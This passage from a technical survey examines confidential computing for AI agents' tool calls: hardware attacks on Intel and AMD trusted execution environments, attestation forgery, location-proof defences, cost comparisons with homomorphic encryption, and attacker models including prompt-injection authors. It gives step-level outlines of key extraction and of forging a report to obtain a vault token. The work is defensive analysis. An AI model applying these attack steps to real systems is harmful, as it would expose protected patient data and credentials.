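With deterministic encryption, an observer who knows that the first write was `0000` also knows the content of the third, without ever decrypting anything.

This is enough to recover a signing key. For each signature, the signing software picks a secret one-time number $k$. To save time, it fills a table with precomputed values and then uses successive pieces of $k$ to look up entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry and matched later traffic against this list, and each match revealed another piece of $k$.

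The one-time number gives away the private key, $d$. A signature on a message with hash $h$ consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who has the signature and knows $k$ can rearrange the equation:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$$

One signature was enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

Intel's older TEE for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to the weaker method on servers to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told them that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

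### The keys that the researchers recovered

Chuang and colleagues tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon system and an AMD Zen 5 EPYC system. On Intel, they attacked both SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

| System | Key recovered | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel server | The server's Provisioning Certification Key | Forge SGX and TDX attestation reports |
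| Intel server in the Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs | The server's private key for that network | Obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data |
| AMD server | Signing keys of a program in a CVM | Sign messages as that program |

An attacker can't use TEE.fail to forge AMD's attestation reports, because AMD's security processor signs them, whereas Intel's signing keys are in main memory. But the attack did work on a processor with AMD's newer feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor, because that feature doesn't stop someone from reading the memory traffic directly. Omega runs on AMD processors, so a physical attacker might be able to recover keys from its CVM in the same way.

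### How an unprotected machine passes attestation

Intel issues a certificate for each server's Provisioning Certification Key. Protected software on the server uses that key to sign a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Anyone who steals the first key can create their own second key and use it to sign reports with any contents, on any computer.

The customer's software follows the signatures back to Intel's certificate and finds nothing wrong. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust status. A client that checks the measurements would reject that report, but an attacker can just as easily forge one with the measurements the client expects.

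The stolen key also undermines attestation for Nvidia GPUs. TEE.fail doesn't break the signature on a GPU's own report, but that report proves only that a genuine GPU is running in protected mode. The customer depends on the CVM to confirm that this GPU is the one processing their data. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers describing the CVM as the "trust anchor" for the GPU.

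Chuang and colleagues used a forged report for the CVM to present a different computer's GPU attestation as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running two applications without TEE protection, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. If the clinic's agent ran on such a machine, the operator could read the doctor's prompts in ordinary memory.

### How a forged report gets the clinic's token

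Suppose the clinic rents an Intel TDX machine for its agent. It keeps the classifier's access token in a vault elsewhere, which sends the token only to a machine with a satisfactory attestation report. An attacker could then get the token as follows:

1. The attacker buys a TDX server and extracts its Provisioning Certification Key.
2. On an ordinary computer, the attacker runs a program that poses as the clinic's agent, and creates a key pair.
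3. The vault sends a nonce and asks for a report.
4. The attacker writes a report with the expected measurement, the nonce and a hash of the new public key, and signs it with the forged attestation key.
5. The vault checks the report, finds that everything matches, and encrypts the token with the attacker's public key.

The attacker only has to get the vault to connect to their own computer, which would be easy for a dishonest hosting company. They never have to touch the server the clinic is paying for. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could use a forged report in a similar way to extract configuration secrets from BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain.

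A DPoP token wouldn't help if the vault tied it to the public key in the report, because the attacker has the matching private key. A vault like Corvic's would limit the damage, because the attacker could make calls through it but couldn't extract the token.

If the classifier used a forged report to obtain photographs, the clinic couldn't cancel those as it can a stolen token.

### Attacks that change memory traffic

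TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, while other interposers alter it, which can corrupt a protected machine's data as well as expose it. TEE.fail was the first interposer attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. WireTap and Battering RAM, published shortly before it, targeted the older DDR4.

| Attack | Memory | Effect on the traffic | Equipment cost | Technologies attacked |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
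| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Observes it | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Observes it | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap, by some of the same researchers as TEE.fail, builds a similar dictionary of ciphertexts. Battering RAM's interposer, by contrast, behaves normally at first, then silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to its developers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then replace encrypted data with an older copy.

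DDR5's redesigned commands block that method, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to keep old data in memory. Its interposer discards writes to selected addresses without the processor detecting it. When the processor next reads one of those addresses, it gets the old content, which still decrypts correctly.

SEV-SNP stops a hypervisor from restoring an old version of Omega's rules about what an agent may do, such as a list of permitted email recipients. But if the write that updates the list is discarded, the old list could stay in force.

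DDRop can also falsify attestation on Intel TDX without stealing a key. The attacker starts their own virtual machine and overwrites its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signs a genuine report containing the false measurement. This works even in TDX's stricter integrity mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to record it, while DDRop runs at full speed. Once the interposer is installed, the attacker can do the rest through software.

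### Extracting AMD's root secret through software

Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

The attacker needs full administrator control of the server and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. An administrator can do both remotely. Another customer on the same server normally can't, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a CVM from such an administrator.

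AMD's design protects against flaws in old firmware by giving each firmware version a different key. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret $r$ and applies a hash function $H$ repeatedly. Firmware with security version $v$ receives

$$k_v = H^{255-v}(r)$$

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies $H$. Firmware with version 20 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 19, but it can't feasibly reverse the hash to get the value for version 21. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign a report that appears to come from newer firmware.

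Shen and Qin got around this by obtaining $r$ itself. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that the chip prevents software from reading the stored root secret but not from modifying it, which let them work out the secret. With it, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version. The clinic's check for outdated firmware would pass because the attacker chooses the version number in the report.

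The full attack affects EPYC Milan. Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same flaw in their start-up code but lack the versioned attestation keys. For their owners, and for Milan owners who don't use SEV-SNP, the danger is that someone could install malicious firmware before the computer reaches its buyer.

In May, AMD published a security notice about the first step. For firmware tampering, it recommends securing the firmware storage, which owners can do by reinstalling an official copy of the firmware. AMD took no action on the second step. It replied on 29 April that the attack depends on the first flaw, which it had already disclosed.

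That reply doesn't resolve the problem for SEV-SNP users. AMD's earlier fix relied on attestation to expose old firmware, and the second step lets an attacker forge that attestation. The vulnerable start-up code is also permanent, so an update can't remove it. A clinic can avoid this risk by not sending secrets to Milan machines.

Newer attacks on AMD processors also work without physical access. *Mior* (September 2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can redirect the security processor's memory traffic while the server starts, then read a CVM's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, a separate project, describes how privileged software can recover CVM data left in the processor's cache.

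### Whether protection should cover physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the interposer attacks work, but both consider them out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no mitigations. Asad and colleagues defend the decision to exclude physical access, arguing that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" it.

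The exclusion is reasonable as a description of what the hardware can do. But cloud companies often present confidential computing as protection from the cloud company itself, and that company has physical access to its servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get to one:

- a technician or contractor could open it
- someone could tamper with it during delivery
- a government could compel the company to give access.

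Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) add in *Proof of Cloud* that the manufacturers do protect against some physical attacks, such as reading a removed memory module. The customer has to rely on the data centre to prevent the rest, but an attestation report contains no evidence that the machine is in a data centre rather than somewhere else, such as the attacker's own office.

The risk depends heavily on who runs the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a large cloud company's guards and access controls make it hard to carry out an interposer attack unnoticed. Compliance with a legal demand is harder to notice, because the company's staff may be able to help without opening the server. With an unknown hosting company, the customer has no comparable assurance. Chuang and colleagues found that some blockchain networks let anyone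 with a valid attestation report join, wherever their machine was.

### Proof of Cloud: checking where a machine is

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that a machine is in an identifiable provider's facility. There are two main versions.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design by Rezabek and colleagues, uses a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security component that records what software a computer has started. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM. The customer then compares the TPM's measurements with those in the CVM's attestation report to check that both came from the same machine. An attacker therefore couldn't simply combine a forged CVM report with a genuine TPM report from another machine.

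The customer must trust the cloud company to issue certificates honestly and keep intruders away from its servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company has good reason to do both, because attacking its own customers would harm its reputation more than the attack would benefit it. That argument is weaker for a single corrupt employee, and it hardly applies to a government order. DCEA also adds another component that might have flaws, the TPM.

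Rezabek and colleagues built their DCEA prototype for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. DCEA doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which records too little about software that starts after the virtual machine launches, so Omega couldn't use DCEA in its present form.

The other version is the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a register of chip identifiers and the places where members have verified the machines. This could help smaller hosting companies that customers have less reason to trust. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists members such as Secret Network, Phala Network and Flashbots, most of them from the blockchain industry. The customer must trust these organisations' checks as well as the security of the site.

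The register takes a lot of work to maintain because someone has to verify each machine and a majority of members must approve each addition. According to the Ritual employee's assessment, only verification by human witnesses was in operation, and there was no register that the public could search. A witness also can't guarantee that nobody opens the server after the visit.

### TEE Anchor: linking a chip to an organisation

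Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simpler check. Each processor has a unique identifier, which the customer can read from its attestation report or from the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for this identifier, and the customer checks it after the normal attestation:

1. The customer's software verifies the attestation report and reads the chip identifier.
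2. It verifies the organisation's certificate and reads the identifier there.
3. It rejects the machine if the two differ, or if the organisation has cancelled the certificate.

This would stop the attack on the clinic's vault if the attacker used a key extracted from their own server. Intel's certificate ties that key to the server's chip, and the cloud company wouldn't have signed a certificate for that chip.

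Sakurai found that TEE Anchor adds 5.2 milliseconds per check on Intel TDX and 5.5 milliseconds on Intel SGX, while obtaining a TPM report for DCEA takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds. TEE Anchor is quick because the customer's software only has to check a few more signatures and compare two identifiers. The organisation still has to register every machine, protect its signing key and cancel certificates when it sells a server. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm, though the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

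The table compares the three approaches. With each of them, the customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

| Method | What the customer learns | Main cost | Whom else the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The machine belongs to a particular cloud company | A TPM report, 300–550 ms | The cloud company and the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members have verified where the machine is | An inspection of each machine | The alliance and the site's operator |
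| TEE Anchor | An organisation has registered the chip as its own | About 5 ms, plus keeping certificates up to date | The organisation |

Cloud companies and chip makers have started to offer similar checks. According to Flashbots, Google now has a public register where customers can check whether a TDX machine's identifier belongs to Google. Sakurai notes that Intel lets a machine's owner sign a statement of ownership, and that AMD can give a cloud company its own keys for signing SEV-SNP reports. Each of these checks covers only one company's machines or one manufacturer's chips, while TEE Anchor works across several manufacturers.

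None of the three strengthens the memory encryption. TEE Anchor relies on nobody being able to physically attack a registered machine, so it doesn't protect against the organisation's own technicians. It also wouldn't stop the Milan attack on a registered server. An administrator could extract the root secret remotely and forge reports with a chip identifier that the organisation had already signed. The clinic's software would accept those reports until someone discovered the theft and cancelled the certificate.

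## What each method costs

The clinic could stop relying on anyone's chips by sending its photograph under homomorphic encryption (HE). The usual objection, that HE adds far too much overhead while a trusted execution environment (TEE) adds very little, is roughly right for most tasks. But the overhead figures vary enormously, and some changed a lot during 2026.

In the table, figures in italics are calculations. The others are measurements, each from one system on its own hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. Where a method adds only a signature or a relay step, the delay column lists that step.

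| Method | Set-up | Added delay per call | Extra data per call | Engineering work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential vault | One record per service | One relay step | Almost none | Move keys out of the agents' reach |
| Stand-ins for secrets | Rules for recognising secrets | 14 microseconds, or about 0.75 s with the optional name detector | Almost none | A filter between the agent and the model provider |
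| DPoP token | A key pair and a login | One signature and one check | A short proof | Changes to the client, the authorization server and the tool |
| Identity-based encryption | A key issuer and a label for each value | One encryption and one decryption per value | Little | A wrapper around each agent |
| Private lookup in a 1 GB database | 13.4 s to prepare the database | 0.12 s on one core | About 0.3 MB | A new lookup service |
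| HE image classifier (the MCP prototype) | 1.8 GB of keys, *192 s at 100 Mbit/s* | 77.8 s | 192 MB, *256 MB as Base64* | Polynomials in place of ReLU, retraining and new accuracy tests |
| TEE (Omega) | *25.5 s* of attestation | About 0.2 s, plus a slightly slower model | Almost none | A protected machine and a trusted list of code measurements |

Protecting a credential adds little computing overhead, and most of the effort goes into getting several parties to change their software. The overhead varies much more between methods when a tool has to compute on protected parameters.

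### Language models inside a TEE

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested SGX and TDX, the two Intel technologies that TEE.fail later attacked, on two servers. Each server had two Intel Xeon processors, with 32 cores per processor in one server and 60 in the other. The tests ran Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model family, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers also ran the smallest model on a protected Nvidia H100 GPU rented from Microsoft's cloud.

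In the main processor tests, the model read 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and wrote 128. It handled six requests at once in the throughput tests and one in the tests of the delay before each new token.

| Where the model ran | Overhead of protection |
|---|---:|
| SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| SGX, two processors | Up to 230% |
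| H100 GPU, throughput only | 4.4–7.5% |

Part of the TDX overhead comes from running in a virtual machine, which added 1.8–5.4% even without protection. The overhead is higher with two processors because the hardware encrypts the traffic between them and the Intel drivers often put data in the wrong processor's memory. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors, and under TDX it could no longer produce a word every 200 milliseconds, which is about as fast as people read.

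Larger batches reduced the throughput loss because the processor did more arithmetic for each piece of data it fetched from encrypted memory. With 16-bit numbers, TDX's overhead fell from 7–10% for small batches to 4–7% for batches of around 512 requests.

Chrapek and colleagues compared costs using Google Cloud's discounted prices for spare machines. With one request at a time, a million tokens cost up to twice as much on the protected H100 as on a processor with TDX. With 128 requests at a time, the costs were equal, because an expensive GPU is good value only when it is busy. Longer inputs also favoured the GPU. An agent usually rereads a long transcript at every step, so a GPU will probably be cheaper for most agents.

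Intel supplied hardware and some funding for the study. Its results for small models on one processor still look believable, because the researchers also published much worse results for two processors.

### Nvidia's newer GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares throughput with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With protection on, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. But an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU lost 34–39% with the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for running models.

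The loss came from the way SGLang moves data. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still copying the last one. In protected mode, the copy goes through an encrypted channel and the GPU waits for it to finish. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU usually lost about 1%, and 6.5% at worst.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found the same bottleneck on the newer B300. The GPU's arithmetic ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but serving a model was much slower. The table shows tokens per second for a 27-billion-parameter model handling 128 requests at once.

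| Scheduling | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overlapping steps (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| One step at a time | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Changing one setting reduces the loss from 21% to 1% if both machines use the same setting. Comparing the fastest figure in each column still gives a loss of 9%.

The performance loss for agents may be larger than these averages, because agents tend to read a lot and write little. On eight B200s, with an input of 1,024 tokens, protection reduced performance by 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens and by about 1% when it wrote 2,048. Many tool calls are shorter than 256 tokens. A server may also move an agent's stored context out of GPU memory while the agent waits for a tool. In a test that repeatedly restored stored context, protection raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, but with one-step scheduling the wait was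 413 milliseconds.

Starting a protected machine can take much longer than attesting it. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote for protected GPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't time start-up or attestation.

Both pairs of researchers work for confidential computing companies (Confidential.ai and Phala), and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. But the two pairs agree on the cause, and both published their poor default results alongside the good ones.

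### How fast encrypted models run now

HE has improved quickly on ordinary GPUs. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the image classifier times below, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports those for BERT and Llama 3, and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the Llama 2 result.

| Model | Parameters | Input | Machine | Time |
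|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| ResNet-20 image classifier | 0.27 million | 32 × 32 colour picture | One H100 | 0.62 s |
| ResNet-20 image classifier | 0.27 million | 32 × 32 colour picture | Eight B200s | 0.30 s |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 128 tokens | One H100 | 15.0 s |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 4.9 s |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 128 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
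| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 4,096 tokens, the last 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per output token |

The encrypted ResNet-20 was right 91.4% of the time, the same as the unencrypted version. Homomorphic encryption can be accurate and reasonably fast for a small classifier.

The Llama 3 times cover only reading the prompt. Writing the output is the bigger problem for an agent because the model produces one token at a time. At the speed Park and colleagues reported, a 50-token tool call would take about half an hour. They also left most of the prompt readable, which suits a clinic whose standing instructions are public and whose patient details come at the end.

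Software accounts for a lot of the progress. Park et al. cite an early version of Cerium that took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama 3 on eight H100s, and the current version takes 62. You et al. report that a later version of Park et al.'s system takes 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s, slightly faster than their own system. Themis (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) is slower, at 366 seconds on one H100, but it is open source.

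Using more GPUs gives faster results but costs more. Llama 3 ran four times as fast on You and colleagues' eight GPUs as on one, so it used twice as much GPU time in total. The model's weights would also need 112 terabytes of memory in the form that Cerium's encrypted arithmetic uses, but Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to just under one terabyte.

Results like these can also make HE look better than it is. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 systems for encrypted language models and found that only a fifth ran a standard model, without retraining or substitutions, on a fully encrypted prompt.

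Special chips might be faster than GPUs, but the evidence is weak. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200 GPUs with the chip designs CraterLake, ARK and Cinnamon, using simulated speeds for the chips. They report that the GPUs were 1.06 to 4.4 times as fast on average. But they also write that Cerium comes "within 3×" of such chips, which implies that the chips are faster. Their ratios also make Cinnamon look worse with eight chips than with four, which would be odd unless the ratios are inverted. Either way, the simulated chips are still slower than unencrypted computing.

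### Why the published slowdown factors differ

Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of HE at up to 10,000 times, in both time and size. Forough and colleagues give a range of 100 to 10,000 times for HE and multiparty computation, in which several parties compute jointly on data that none of them can read alone. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate roughly 10,000 times for language models.

Cerium's results on one H100 cover nearly all of that range. The factors are approximate because the ordinary GPU times are rounded to a single digit.

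| Model | Encrypted, on the GPU | Ordinary, on the same GPU | Slowdown | Ordinary, on a CPU | Slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-20 | 0.62 s | 0.003 s | 200 times | 0.005 s | 120 times |
| BERT-Base | 36.1 s | 0.007 s | 5,200 times | 0.5 s | 70 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 370 s | 0.03 s | 12,000 times | 1.5 s | 250 times |

Ordinary Llama 3 runs about 50 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, so the slowdown from encryption looks about 50 times larger when the same encrypted run is compared with the GPU. Comparing it with the CPU is reasonable if the clinic would otherwise use one, but the result combines the slowdown from encryption with the speedup from a better machine.

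The slowdown also depends on the task. The encrypted BERT run needed 997 bootstraps (slow steps that refresh a ciphertext), and the Llama run needed 5,890. Unencrypted ResNet-20 also gains less from a GPU, probably because one tiny image can't keep the GPU busy, and this makes HE's slowdown look smaller.

A method can make a safety check many times slower and still add only a short wait. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a service that checks an agent's proposed tool calls for danger without reading them. Software on the user's side turns each call into 256 numbers and encrypts them, and the service compares the encrypted numbers with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe calls.

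The comparison took 0.176 seconds on one processor thread with encryption and 19 microseconds without it. Encryption made it about 9,000 times slower, but most agents could tolerate the delay before an important action. Turning the call into numbers took longer, nearly half a second. Each check sends about 0.33 MB and returns 0.13 MB, so the network adds little delay.

### The cost of the clinic's call

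For the clinic, the total wait matters more than the slowdown. If it makes $n$ calls after one set-up, the average time per call is

$$t = \frac{S}{n} + \frac{8 \times \tfrac{4}{3} B}{r} + c$$

where $S$ is the set-up time in seconds, $B$ the size of the data in bytes, $r$ the connection speed in bits per second and $c$ the time for computation and checks. The factor $\tfrac{4}{3}$ is the cost of Base64.

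Suppose the encrypted photograph is 100 MB, between the 34 MB of a tightly packed one and the 192 MB of the prototype's cat picture. Base64 encoding increases it to about 133 MB, which takes 10.7 seconds to upload at 100 Mbit/s, before any computation. Sending raw binary would take 8 seconds.

Suppose the classifier runs in a TEE where the attestation steps take as long as they do in Omega. The three attestations that Bodea and colleagues timed take 25.5 seconds in total, or 25.5 milliseconds per call if the clinic reuses them for 1,000 calls. Measuring the input and result adds about 0.2 seconds to each call, so after roughly 130 calls, these measurements have taken more time in total than the attestations. Sending the photograph takes 16 milliseconds.

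The next table compares the two methods under different assumptions. For HE, it uses ResNet-20's 0.62 seconds and the prototype's 1.8 GB of evaluation keys. These figures come from different systems, so the totals are only illustrative.

| Assumptions | TEE, per call | HE, per call |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 calls at 100 Mbit/s | 0.24 s | 11.5 s |
| 1,000 calls at 1 Gbit/s | 0.23 s | 1.7 s |
| 1,000 calls at 100 Mbit/s, with a larger classifier | 0.24 s | 41 s |
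| One call at 100 Mbit/s | 25.7 s | 203 s |
| One call at 1 Gbit/s | 25.7 s | 20.9 s |
| 1,000 calls at 100 Mbit/s, with full attestation every time | 25.7 s | 11.5 s |

The larger classifier takes 224-by-224-pixel images, which have 49 times as many pixels as ResNet-20's input images. If computing time grew in proportion, one H100 would need about 30 seconds. A real skin classifier might take longer because it would probably also be deeper.

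The TEE is faster in four of the six cases. HE is faster if the clinic has a fast connection and makes only one call, or if it repeats the full attestation for every call. These two results may not hold for a small classifier, which has far fewer weights to hash than a language model. Attesting the language model takes 15.6 of the TEE call's 25.5 seconds. Without that part, a TEE call with full attestation would take about 10 seconds, less than HE in both cases.

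Homomorphic encryption would be faster if its developers reduced the amount of data it sends. A 1 MB ciphertext would upload in about a tenth of a second at 100 Mbit/s, and the computation would then take longer than the upload. This is already true of private lookups, which is why they are practical while encrypted language models are not.

For a single photograph, delay is a bigger obstacle than money. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), 30 seconds of encrypted computation costs 2.5 cents. The clinic could easily afford that for each mole, and a doctor could wait 41 seconds for the answer, but an agent that makes 50 such calls in a row would take more than half an hour.

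## Which attackers each method stops

The right method for the clinic also depends on whom it wants to keep out. Seven attackers could matter for the call to the skin classifier:

- a curious tool operator, who runs the classifier correctly but keeps what it receives
- a gateway that relays the call and reads it on the way
- a cloud operator with full control of a machine's software
- someone with physical access to that machine
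- the author of a prompt injection
- an observer on the network, who sees the size, timing and destination of messages but not their contents
- a server that returns false results.

### Who can copy the credential

The table shows whether each method stops the attacker from getting a usable credential. The rows for the cloud operator and physical access refer to the machine that runs the agent.

| Attacker | Bearer token over TLS | Credential vault | DPoP token | Agent in a TEE |
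|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious tool operator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Relaying gateway | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Cloud operator | No | If the vault runs elsewhere | If the private key is out of reach | Yes |
| Person with physical access | No | If the vault runs elsewhere | If the private key is out of reach | No |
| Author of a prompt injection | If the agent can't read the token | Yes | If the agent can't read the private key | If the agent can't read the token |
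| Observer of sizes and timing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server that returns false results | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |

A vault does not protect the real key from the tool operator or the gateway, because it adds the key before the request reaches them. Exposure to the operator matters less if the key works only with the operator's own classifier. A thief who finds the key in the operator's logs is a greater danger.

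DPoP is rated only "mostly" against the gateway because the gateway may be able to change the body of a call it relays, though it can't use the token to make new calls. The prompt injection row covers only copying a credential, not misusing one that the agent can't read. The last row isn't relevant because a false diagnosis can harm a patient even if nobody touches the token.

The vault and DPoP work well together. If the vault runs on a separate machine and holds the DPoP private key, neither the agent's host nor the tool ever has everything it needs to make a new call on its own.

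### Who can read the photograph

For the photograph, the cloud operator and the person with physical access could be at either end of the call. The "tool's end" is the machine that runs the classifier, and the "agent's end" is the machine that runs the agent.

| Attacker | Identity-based encryption | HE, including private lookups | Agent in a TEE | Agent and tool in TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious tool operator | No | Yes | No | If the attested code doesn't keep the photograph |
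| Relaying gateway | Yes | Yes | No | If the encryption ends inside the tool's TEE |
| Cloud operator | No | At the tool's end | At the agent's end | At both ends |
| Person with physical access | No | At the tool's end | No | No |
| Author of a prompt injection | If the agent can't decrypt the data | Not without a rule on tool calls | Not without a rule on tool calls | Not without a rule on tool calls |
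| Observer of sizes and timing | Hides contents only | Hides contents only | Hides contents only | Hides contents only |
| Server that returns false results | No | No | No | Partly |

Homomorphic encryption (HE) is the only method here that stops a technician with an interposer at the tool's end from reading the photograph, because the server's memory never contains it unencrypted. But HE doesn't protect the agent's end. If the clinic ran its encryption software on an ordinary rented machine, the machine's operator could read both the photograph and the secret key.

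TEEs protect against false results better than HE does, because attestation stops the operator from secretly substituting a classifier that uses less compute, and HE has no such check. The approved classifier may still make mistakes.

### Four attacker classes in the Imperial College survey

In their May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues sort attackers into four classes, in order of increasing strength:

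- A1, an external attacker, writes malicious inputs such as prompt injections and watches what is visible from outside.
- A2, a compromised co-tenant, controls another customer's software on the same cloud hardware and looks for indirect clues such as cache timing.
- A3, a malicious infrastructure operator, controls the hypervisor, the cloud management software and the "physical hardware configuration".
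- A4, a compromised agent, takes part in a task with other agents and forges messages or plants false information.

A2 is worth adding to the seven attackers above. The survey's example is LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one customer reconstruct another's conversation with a model from data left in shared GPU memory.

For tool calls, though, the scheme is too coarse. A1 groups the author of a prompt injection with the outside observer, but a rule on tool calls doesn't stop the observer, and padding messages to a standard size doesn't stop the injection. A3 groups operators who control the software with those who control the hardware, though TEEs are much better at resisting the first. Forough and colleagues list invasive physical attacks as a remaining risk, but readers can't tell from the label A3 alone which kind of operator a system can resist.

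Asad and colleagues make this distinction more clearly. The same company usually runs the hypervisor and looks after the hardware, and AMD's design protects against that company in the first role but relies on its honesty in the second.

The curious tool operator doesn't fit any of the survey's attacker classes. It receives the photograph because the clinic sends it, and the survey excludes misuse of data intentionally sent outside the protected area. A server that deliberately returns false results doesn't fit well either, unless it is a compromised agent. These limits are reasonable for a survey of TEEs, but they leave out the operator that receives the data in every tool call.

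The survey also rates seven systems against nine security goals. One goal, *tool-call integrity*, requires that an infrastructure attacker can't alter a call or its parameters, and that the system releases the call only under the intended policy. Only Omega and AttestMCP, a proposed extension to MCP, get full marks for it, and the other five systems get none. Tool-call integrity doesn't require the parameters to be secret, and none of the nine goals covers whether the tool's operator can read them, so full marks on all nine wouldn't show that the photograph was safe.

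Omega also gets full marks for keeping the model's inputs confidential, while AttestMCP gets none. The survey describes AttestMCP as "TEE-backed", but *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a design that uses signed certificates and message authentication codes, with no TEE. AttestMCP can show that a message came from a certified server and that nobody changed it, but anyone who decrypts the connection can still read the message.

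### What the clinic has to trust

The next table covers only the secrecy of the photograph while the tool processes it.

| What the clinic has to trust | HE | Tool in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Its own machine and software | Yes | Yes |
| A mathematical assumption | Learning with errors is hard | Standard encryption and signatures are secure |
| The chip's manufacturer | No | Yes |
| The code that runs the tool | No | Yes |
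| Whoever has the server in their custody | No | Yes |

Homomorphic encryption (HE) mostly requires trusting the clinic's side. Poorly written software there can still leak the key, for example by retrying too often after bad results or by publishing exact decrypted scores.

A TEE removes the need to trust the hypervisor and the cloud company's other software, but Asad and colleagues call this "concentrated trust in one" party, the manufacturer. The clinic also has to trust the approved code for as long as it runs. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that passes Omega's checks will keep behaving as expected, and don't try to defend against someone taking it over later.

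HE's mathematical assumption has recently come under more scrutiny. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE. This is a form of the learning with errors problem that uses polynomials, and CKKS and BFV both depend on it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, assessed the finding in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If the number of polynomials stays fixed and their degree is $n$, the attack takes about

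$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps, which grows much more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected.

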